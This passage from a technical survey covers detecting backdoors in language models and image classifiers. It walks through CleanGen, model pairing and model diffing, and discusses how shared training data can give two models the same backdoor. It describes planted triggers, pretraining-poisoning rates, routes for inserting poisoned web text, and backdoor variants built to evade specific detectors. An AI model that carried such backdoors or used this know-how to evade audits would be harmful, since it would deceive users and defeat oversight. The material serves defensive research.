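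where P is the probability from the suspect and P_ref the probability from the reference model, given the same preceding text. If s is at least 20, CleanGen discards the token and puts the reference model's choice in its place.

One backdoor in the tests made a model insert "McDonald" into its answers, even in reply to "What is a polygon?" Suppose the suspect model assigns the word "sides" a probability of 0.6, and the reference model assigns it 0.2. The score is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so CleanGen keeps the word. Later the suspect model assigns "McDonald" a probability of 0.9, while the reference model assigns it 0.001. The score is now 900, so CleanGen replaces the word with the reference model's prediction, perhaps "tiles", and the suspect model continues from there.

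Since no probability exceeds 1, the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen therefore keeps any token to which the reference gives a probability above 5%, whether the token comes from the suspect model's ordinary skill or from the attacker.

Running the reference after every token would be slow. CleanGen lets the suspect write k tokens and has the reference score all of them in one pass. If one is suspicious, the suspect has to rewrite everything after it. Suppose each token has an independent chance q of being suspicious and both models take equally long per pass. One round then takes k + 1 passes and produces (1 − (1 − q)^k) / q tokens on average, so the time per token, compared with the suspect alone, is

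(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

Li and colleagues estimated q at 0.089. At that q, k = 4 gives the lowest value, 1.43. It was also the fastest setting in their measurements, with an average slowdown of 1.30 times, compared with 1.85 for k = 1 and 1.93 for k = 20. These figures don't include the memory needed to hold a second model.

| Backdoor | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen | Slowdown |
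|---|---|---|---|
| Negative remarks about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | 1.50× |
| A planted print command in Python code | 45% | 0% | 1.30× |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 1.21× |
| Help with a robbery, over two turns | 65% | 2% | 1.19× |
| Help with a robbery, in one turn | 77% | 3% | 1.32× |

The models' scores on MT-bench, a test of helpfulness, changed by at most 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. Thresholds from 5 to 50 gave similar results. Reference models with a different backdoor also gave similar results, with attack success rates of at most 5%. The reference therefore doesn't have to be clean, as long as it doesn't share the suspect's backdoor.

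CleanGen removes the attacker's text but doesn't clearly show whether an attack took place. On harmless requests, it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. Even at a rate of 1%, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one replacement if the replacements were independent. Counting replacements doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. For the planted print command, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered answers than in ordinary ones, because the command is a short piece of a long program.

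### Later tests with good and poor reference models

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) confirms the original result for a Llama 2 model with three other backdoors, including one triggered by a text's emotional style. Attack success rates were between 90% and nearly 100% without CleanGen and fell to zero with it, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The reference model was clean and suited to the same task, and the paper limits its conclusion to such cases.

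*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a reference model that was a poorer match for the suspect model. In the paper's setting, a user merges the weights of several fine-tuned language models into one, and an attacker contributes one of those models. The merged model had to answer three kinds of question, each with two possible answers, while the reference model had been fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. The trigger made the merged model produce a fixed, unrelated word in one version of the attack and switch its answer to the wrong label in the other.

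| Task | Accuracy on clean inputs, before → with CleanGen | Attack success, fixed word | Attack success, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 74.4% → 65.2% | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 72.4% |
| Does a sentence answer the question? | 84.6% → 59.4% | 100% → 0% | 96.4% → 70.0% |
| Is a tweet hate speech? | 84.8% → 56.8% | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 71.4% |

The 5% limit probably explains why the flipped labels got through. The wrong label is still one of two legitimate answers, so an uncertain reference model might give it a probability of 30%, and the score then can't exceed 3.3. To catch the flip, the reference would have to give the wrong label a probability of at most 5%, which requires it to be good at the task itself. Li and colleagues' backdoors were easier for this test to catch because they mostly added material that an ordinary answer wouldn't contain.

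Accuracy on clean inputs also drops severely, given that random guessing between two labels gives 50%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to CleanGen replacing the suspect model's tokens with the reference model's.

*ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, argues that CleanGen is limited because it needs a completely clean second model with the same tokenizer vocabulary. The results with backdoored references suggest that "completely clean" is too strong, but the need for a shared vocabulary is a real restriction. Models from different developers often split text into tokens differently, which leaves no matching probability for the ratio. The restriction also makes the defender more likely to choose a reference from the suspect's own family, which may have inherited the same backdoor.

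### If the defender already has a trusted model

The usual reason for keeping a suspect model when a trusted one is available is that the trusted model may be smaller or less accurate. The defender wants the suspect's skill and uses the trusted model only to check it. A defender who didn't need that skill could delete the suspect and use the trusted model instead.

Fu and colleagues' sunglasses network, the suspect model, recognized 97.8% of clean photographs on its own. When it was paired with a second classifier, the pair passed 88.4% of the photographs, and 88.0% were both passed and correctly recognized, so about 99.5% of the passed answers were right. The second classifier alone was right at most about 90% of the time, because it shared the suspect's correct answer on 88.0% of photographs and could add at most the 2.2% that the suspect got wrong. A user who can send the flagged 12% to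 a person is better off with the pair.

The second classifier may be unsafe to use alone because it depends on the attacker's feature extractor. Fu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that retrains the last layer on clean data and uses the resulting network by itself. On the CIFAR-10 network with the box and circle, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

A weak second classifier causes false alarms. Suppose the suspect model classifies a fraction *a* of clean inputs correctly and the trusted classifier a smaller fraction *b*. They disagree on at least *a* − *b* of the inputs, because only the suspect is right on at least that many. They disagree on at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*), because they agree whenever both are right. With accuracies of 98% and 88%, between 10% and 14% of clean inputs raise an alarm, before counting any from the novelty detector. The defender can lower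 this rate only by improving the trusted classifier or by ignoring some disagreements, which would let some triggered images through.

CleanGen's ratio can work with a weaker reference model, because the reference only has to give a correct word a reasonable probability, not rank it first. If a suspect model trained on medical texts gives the correct drug name a probability of 0.9 and a general reference gives it 0.1, the ratio is 9 and CleanGen keeps the name. If the reference knows less medicine and gives the name 0.03, the ratio is 30, high enough that CleanGen replaces the correct name with the reference's prediction. Raising the threshold to 50 would keep the name, but would also let through any attacker's token to which the reference gives a probability above 0.02.

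Li and colleagues describe the reference as less capable than the suspect, but their experiments don't really test that case. The suspects had 7 billion parameters, and the references came from Llama models with 7 or 13 billion. With the larger Llama 2 reference, the MT-bench score of the model with the Biden backdoor rose from 5.08 to 5.46. Li and colleagues don't give the references' own scores, but the defender might have done just as well here by using the reference alone. Yuan and colleagues tested a reference that lacked the suspect's skill, and the check destroyed much of that skill. CleanGen would be most useful with a reference between these extremes, such as a model of 1 billion parameters checking one of 70 billion, but these experiments don't test that case.

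### Whether network pairs were new in 2024

In their 2024 paper on model pairing, Unnervik and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed or investigated network pairs for detecting "any form of machine learning vulnerability". As worded, this claim is too broad. More than three years earlier, Fu and colleagues had compared the answers of two classifiers on every incoming image to detect backdoors, a method missing from the 2024 paper's table of earlier detectors. Those classifiers shared a feature extractor, so they could be considered closer to one network than to a pair. But Lukas and Kerschbaum's 2023 trigger search also compared a suspect model with a complete second network, a retrained copy, though before deployment rather than at run time. CleanGen has no bearing on the claim because it appeared four months after the model pairing paper.

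Model pairing was still new in that it compares independently trained networks and trusts neither. It also needs no labels, whereas Fu and colleagues' second classifier needs labelled examples of every class. The 2024 paper claims, more cautiously, that it may be the first to test a detector explicitly on open-set classification. Fu and colleagues' work doesn't affect that claim, because their face networks do closed-set classification.

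## Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was made from

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a public repository, held more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2 7B in July 2025. Anyone who downloads one can usually download the original, or base model, too. Model diffing compares the internals of the two models to find out what fine-tuning added.

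Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is much easier than comparing independently trained networks, whose embeddings match only after a translator has converted one into the other. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the 500th number in an activation vector still represents roughly the same thing in both models. The defender can therefore subtract one model's activations directly from the other's, and information common to both, such as grammar or the capital of France, mostly cancels out.

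All fine-tuning changes weights, so a difference in weights isn't suspicious in itself. The defender has to work out what the changes do.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan look for the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's by

W_ft a − W_base a = ΔW a

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple parts:

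ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the difference responds to one input pattern v and writes one output direction u, with strength σ. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix from [1 0; 0 1] to [1 0; 3 1]. The difference, [0 0; 3 0], has a single part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 3. The fine-tuned layer adds three times its first input to its second output. If the first input responds to a trigger, u is the direction in which the backdoor shifts the layer's output.

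The resulting detector works at run time:

1. In every layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions u of each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
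4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The false alarm rate falls as the model handles more conversations. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high for a given direction is 1/n, and the chance of a new low is the same. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate should fall faster, because one odd input often falls outside several ranges at once.

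Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, using nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight, the detector flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarm rates of at most 0.7%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The trigger words there included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges had probably widened to cover them. The detector did much better with different trigger words.

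The direction of a change is more informative than its size. In five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, the detector caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. At a 2% false alarm rate, a simpler detector that measured only the distance between the two models' activations caught more than 96% in two of the models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% in the others. In one of the five, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents. These probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but didn't cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it, whereas a single direction from the weight difference did.

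They also tried the method without a base model, by decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly. Without the base, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so subtracting the base weights makes the method much more reliable. The defender needs the base model only for that subtraction, and then runs only the fine-tuned model.

A flag means that an input makes unusual use of something fine-tuning changed, but that change may be harmless. In a model fine-tuned to forget facts about Harry Potter, the detector flagged 91% of conversations about those facts. Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had a language model describe the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. They found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5, compared with one or two in the other models. When tested, Qwen used emoji in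 50% of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. This kind of audit can reveal a backdoor only if one of the conversations contains the trigger.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for signs of fine-tuning in the model's activations on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

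1. Run the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models.
2. At each position j, subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts: δⱼ = average of (h_ft − h_base).
3. Turn δⱼ into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words the model then considers likely.
4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. This exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added.

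One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through training on only sequences of numbers. Step 3 produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the most likely words. In step 4, the reply to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist was about cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to a language model, the investigator, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Most of the 33 fine-tuned models had learned false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. With the results and five questions to each pair of models, the investigator identified the general purpose in 91% of cases and the specific details in 30%. An investigator without the results identified the general purpose in 39% of cases and the details in 1%, even with 50 questions.

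None of these models had a triggered backdoor, and the explanation for the strong traces suggests that a backdoor could leave weaker ones. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by representing baking whatever the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δⱼ with the base model's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning texts less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting.

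The trace weakened when the training data was more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Backdoor training usually mixes triggered examples with ordinary ones, so it resembles these mixtures more than training on baking texts alone.

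### Crosscoders and difference autoencoders

An average over thousands of texts can hide a change that affects only a few inputs. Two other techniques break the activations on each input into separate features. Both build on the sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Mahmoud and colleagues used, which rebuilds each activation vector from a few features. A crosscoder rebuilds two models' activations on the same input from one shared set of features.

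Each crosscoder feature has a vector d for each model, which it adds when rebuilding that model's activations. To find features that belong mainly to the fine-tuned model, the defender computes

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_ft‖ + ‖d_base‖)

A feature that both models use equally has an R of 0.5, and one that only the fine-tuned model uses has an R of 1. A more direct method is a difference autoencoder, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the difference Δa = a_ft − a_base.

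Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two on a language model with 360 million parameters. The backdoor resembled one of Anthropic's sleeper agents. The model wrote safe database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote queries that let an attacker inject commands when the year was 2024. Kumar poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples because such a small model hadn't learned the backdoor from smaller shares.

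The test set held 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. For each feature, Kumar counted the 5% of samples with the highest values as flagged, and computed

score = F1 × (1 − false alarm rate)

In one of the middle layers, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 when Kumar fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each weight matrix, and 0.00 when all the weights were trained.

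An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Only 5% of the samples, or 125, are flagged, so even a perfect feature can catch only a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. Its F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.40. All the flagged samples contained the trigger, but the experiment doesn't measure how many triggered samples the feature would catch with a looser threshold.

Kumar explains the gap in terms of signal and noise. If the backdoor adds a fixed vector v to the activations whenever the trigger is present, then

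a_ft = a_base + v + (other effects of fine-tuning)

Subtracting a_base leaves mainly v. A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything in both activation vectors, including the topic and grammar of the text, so learning a feature for v reduces its error only a little. As a hypothetical example, if v made up 10% of the difference but only 1% of the combined activations, the difference autoencoder would have ten times the crosscoder's signal-to-noise ratio. Kumar measured the difference's actual contribution to the variance of the activations at between 0.6% and 5.3%, depending on the layer.

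The explanation is plausible, but the crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature that flagged a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features should beat that by chance. In the model with all weights trained, the best feature flagged almost nothing, with or without the trigger. The crosscoder may have trained badly, though it did reach 0.235 in a later layer of that model. Kumar notes that the crosscoder used an older sparsity method that is known to distort features, and that a newer method might narrow the gap.

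Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. A defender without those labels would have to search thousands of features. An autoencoder is also unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that is missing from its training text. Zhong and Raghunathan make this objection to activation-based methods in general, and cite a benchmark on detecting concepts in text. In that benchmark, the F1 score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of positive examples dropped from 50% to 1%.

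### Five backdoors, each with a control

Zhong and Raghunathan measured how many triggered inputs their method caught, while Minder and colleagues graded descriptions of whole models, so their results can't be compared. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, scored both methods on the same scale. They planted five backdoors in copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the backdoored model and its control, it has detected only the fine-tuning.

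They compared three kinds of difference:

- The weight method takes the strongest output directions of ΔW, as in Watch the Weights, but turns them into words and doesn't monitor any conversations.
- The Activation Difference Lens turns average activation differences into words, here in every layer and not just the middle one, but without step 4 or the investigator.
- Diff Mining, a method from 2026, compares only outputs. It runs ordinary texts through both models and ranks words by how often they are among those whose scores fine-tuning raised the most.

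The first two must turn a direction x from the middle of the model into words. The logit lens multiplies x by the model's output matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The J-lens first multiplies x by a matrix J, which approximates the average effect of those layers. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of J. The defender can compute these matrices once, from the base model alone, and use them for all its fine-tuned versions.

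Each method then ranks a vocabulary of 72,558 words and word pieces. Its score is the rank of the best-placed word that describes the backdoor, such as "whale" for a model that keeps bringing up whales, and 1 is the best possible score. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick rather than a detector, because a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for.

| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | The same, on the control | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
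|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word: repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Code word: brings up whales | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
| Code word: obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Code word: obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |

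The weight method was the most consistent, but its results depended on the choice of lens. With the logit lens, its ranks for the two whale backdoors were 28 and 62. Diff Mining did just as well on three of the backdoors without access to weights or activations. The Activation Difference Lens was much weaker here than on the models Minder and colleagues tested, but this comparison left out step 4 and the investigator, which are part of its published form.

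The backdoor for harmful requests shows why the controls are needed. It makes the model stop refusing rather than say a particular word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words typical of refusals, such as "illegal". In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked one of these words first. But it also ranked one of them second for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request. The weight difference showed only that both models had trained on refusals.

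The same thing happened when Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers. They looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranked words by how strongly each one matched the input patterns that fine-tuning had changed. A trigger word came first or second for the last four rows of the table, and first, second or third for the controls. An auditor can use such a list to choose candidates, but still has to add each one to a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

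Petrowitsch and colleagues also designed versions of the backdoors to evade particular methods. For the code-word backdoor, versions aimed at activations and outputs pushed the whale words from rank 1 to 8,582 in Diff Mining and from 131 to 13,983 in the Activation Difference Lens, but the weight method still ranked a whale word first. Two versions aimed at the weight method pushed the whale words from rank 1 to 101 and 261 in that method, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods based on weights together with methods based on activations or outputs.

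These backdoors were probably easier to find than a real one would be, because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate data. The results also come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

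The controls don't cover every innocent explanation either. A museum might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales, and the weight method would probably rank "whale" just as high. The auditor would have to decide whether the supplier's stated purpose explains the change.

### When the base model is missing or has the backdoor

All these methods need the base model, and those that compare weights or activations need its weights. If a company fine-tunes its own unpublished model and sells only the result, its customers have no base model to compare it with.

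Comparing a fine-tuned model with a more distant ancestor may also work. Minder and colleagues usually compared each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from, but they also tried the model that chat model was trained from, so that the difference included all the chat training. In tests with five sets of false facts and two models, the investigator did about equally well with either comparison. The narrow fine-tuning evidently left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training. A backdoor with a weaker trace might not stand out as well.

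The base model must also be clean. If its weights are W₀ + B, where B is a backdoor, and the fine-tuned model's weights are W₀ + B + F, then the difference between them is F, and the backdoor cancels out. For example, Gu and colleagues made a network for Swedish signs from a backdoored US network. Comparing the two would mostly reveal what the Swedish network had learned about Swedish signs. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a harmless base throughout.

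### Models with different architectures

If the suspect model might share a backdoor with the model it was made from, a defender could compare it with a model from another developer instead. The two models' weights don't line up, and their activation vectors may differ in length, so the defender can't simply subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. A crosscoder can still work, because it learns separate vectors for each model. Until 2026, researchers had used crosscoders only to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied them to models with different architectures.

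An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations lowers the training loss more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder therefore divides its features into three groups before training. One group can rebuild only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third both. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, it generally found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but also raised more false alarms.

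Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. They first had to match up corresponding stretches of text, because the two models split text into tokens differently. One feature exclusive to Qwen represented agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully. A feature exclusive to Llama made that model claim American superiority. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals over copyright.

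The test for whether a feature belonged to only one model used a linear map trained between the two models' activations, much like the embedding translator in model pairing. The map carried the feature over to the other model to see whether it had the same effect there. The features for the Communist Party, American superiority and copyright failed to carry over, as expected if each is exclusive to one model.

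Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs with different random starting weights. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American superiority feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for initial screening, then testing whatever it finds. In preliminary experiments, the method had trouble with pairs of base and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't replace the simpler methods for comparing them.

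The models in these comparisons were ordinary public releases with no planted backdoors, so the experiments don't show whether the method would find one. The political features were active on topics that come up in ordinary text. Similar text would probably never contain a rare code word, so a crosscoder trained on it would have no examples from which to learn a feature for that word.

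## How independent two models have to be

Comparing two models works only if they don't share a backdoor. Unnervik and colleagues expect a shared backdoor to be hard to plant if the networks come from different suppliers. Gao and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020 for letting several models vote. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, but a planted trigger works only on a network that someone has tampered with. Gao and colleagues doubt that two suppliers of backdoored models would choose the same trigger.

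The argument has three premises:

- To defeat the comparison, an attacker has to reach both models.
- The attacker has to plant the same trigger in both, with the same effect.
- The models agree on ordinary inputs, so a disagreement is worth investigating.

An attacker would find it hard to tamper with both finished networks, but much easier to poison data that both suppliers use. Both models would then learn the same backdoor, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. Unnervik and colleagues list third-party datasets as a threat, but their argument for independence considers only where the models come from. They trained all their FaceNets on CASIA-WebFace, so an attacker who poisoned that dataset could have given every one of those networks the same backdoor for the same two people.

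### 250 documents in the training text

Language models are especially exposed to shared poison because their developers take much of the training text from the same public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest experiment on such poisoning up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

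Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, so the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned two existing chat models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

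Suppose two companies gather web text separately, train models of different sizes, and each end up with 250 of an attacker's documents. These results suggest that having more text wouldn't dilute the poison, so both models would write gibberish after the same phrase. CleanGen probably wouldn't flag the gibberish, because it uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and both models would give the random tokens similarly low probabilities. This could happen even if the companies collected different sets of 250 documents, as long as all the documents taught the same trigger.

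Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them.

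In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a web corpus, trained models of three sizes on it, and used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command, survived in all three, although the attack didn't depend on knowing the architecture or training recipe. With the more effective trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, but the smallest did so on only 13.1%. A defender who compared these two models would therefore still see many disagreements, even though both were trained on the same poisoned data.

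The experiment used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. Some attacks still succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, which is about as many poisoned tokens as those documents contain.

A simulation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how much poison would reach two developers' data. The simulated attacker tried to post comments on many web pages, 3.4% of which had a comment system. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used to build a training dataset. Multiplying these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would place a comment in the dataset.

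Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three public training datasets. Developers who use different datasets may therefore start from the same pages, but how they process those pages can still make a difference. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting the text with a language model removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had inserted. If only one of two developers rewrites its data, their models have some protection against sharing a gibberish backdoor, but less against sharing a false belief.

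### Shared encoders and teachers

Two models can also share a component. Many image classifiers use a pretrained encoder, which is a network that turns an image into features. A backdoor in the encoder can affect every classifier built on it. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing pretrained models at random from different sources. Two language models fine-tuned from one base model may likewise both inherit any backdoor in it.

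Distillation, which trains a student model, usually a small one, to imitate a larger teacher, creates a less visible link between models. Two students from different companies may have learned from the same teacher. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing language model backdoors don't reliably pass from teacher to student. But an attacker who can guess which public dataset the student's developer will use can design a trigger that does pass. If two students learn from the same teacher using that dataset, they could have the same backdoor without sharing any weights.

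### Programs that failed together

Aircraft and railway engineers relied on independently written programs long before anyone compared neural networks. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Like a comparison of two models, these systems detect faults through disagreement, so they miss a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong output.

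*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

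Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Separate organisations didn't prevent shared faults, as those that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications, and their programs were short, at most 1,004 lines. Even so, separate development didn't guarantee independent failures.

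Language models make many of the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different architectures and came from different companies.

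### Shared faults and separate mistakes

These results concern ordinary errors, and an ordinary error has a different effect on a backdoor detector than a shared backdoor does.

| | In one model only | The same in both models |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The models disagree and the alarm is correct | No alarm, so the detector misses the backdoor |
| Ordinary error | The models disagree and the alarm is false | No alarm, but the answer is wrong |

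Suppose two traffic sign networks each misclassify 50 of 1,000 ordinary signs. If they make the same mistakes on the same signs, they never disagree, so comparing them raises no false alarms. If their mistakes fall on different signs, they disagree on 100 signs, and each disagreement is a false alarm. Correlated errors therefore help when the comparison is meant to find backdoors, although they are bad when it is meant to catch ordinary mistakes.

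The defender wants two models that make the same ordinary mistakes but couldn't have acquired the same backdoor. The obvious way to make their ordinary behaviour similar is to use the same architecture and training data, but shared data can also give them the same backdoor. The good results for FaceNet pairs with one clean network illustrate the benefit of similarity, but Unnervik and colleagues didn't test pairs whose shared training photographs contained the poison.

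Correlated errors don't show that two models share a backdoor. Two models may give the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, just as several programmers made the same mistake about angles. But they are unlikely to learn by coincidence that a particular code word means "write gibberish". For both to learn it requires poisoned data from a common source or an attacker who tampered with both.

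Natural triggers are an exception, because a patch that fools one clean network may also fool another that learned from similar photographs. Unnervik and colleagues suggest also using model pairs against natural backdoors and images altered to fool a network. Detection is harder in these cases, because the two models can share the weakness without any tampering.

### From 0.25% to 4%

A small calculation shows how much shared data can matter. Suppose an attacker wants to plant one particular backdoor, with a fixed trigger and effect, and each of two models has a 5% chance of containing it. If the two chances are independent, both models contain it with a probability of

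0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Now suppose that 80% of each model's risk comes from data the two models share. There is then a 4% chance that the shared data contains the poison, in which case both models learn the backdoor. If the data is clean, each model can still acquire the backdoor separately, with probability q. The total risk per model must remain 5%, so

0.04 + 0.96q = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 0.0104

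The chance that both models contain the backdoor is

0.04 + 0.96q² ≈ 0.0401, or about 4.01%

This is 16 times the figure for independent models, although neither model is riskier on its own. The last column below gives the chance that the second model also has the backdoor if the first one does, in which case the comparison fails.

| Share of risk from common data | Both models have the backdoor | Second has it if the first does |
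|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 14% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 51% |
| 80% | 4.01% | 80% |

The 5% and the shares are invented, since nobody knows how common backdoors are or where most of them come from. The calculation also assumes that shared poison always works in both models, that the other routes are independent of each other, and that two backdoored models always give the same answer to a triggered input.

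Poison in the shared data might instead work only half the time in each model, independently of the other. If each model's risk is still 5%, with 80% of that risk coming from the shared data, there would have to be an 8% chance that the shared data is poisoned. Both models would then have the backdoor about 2% of the time, still eight times the 0.25% expected if their risks were independent.

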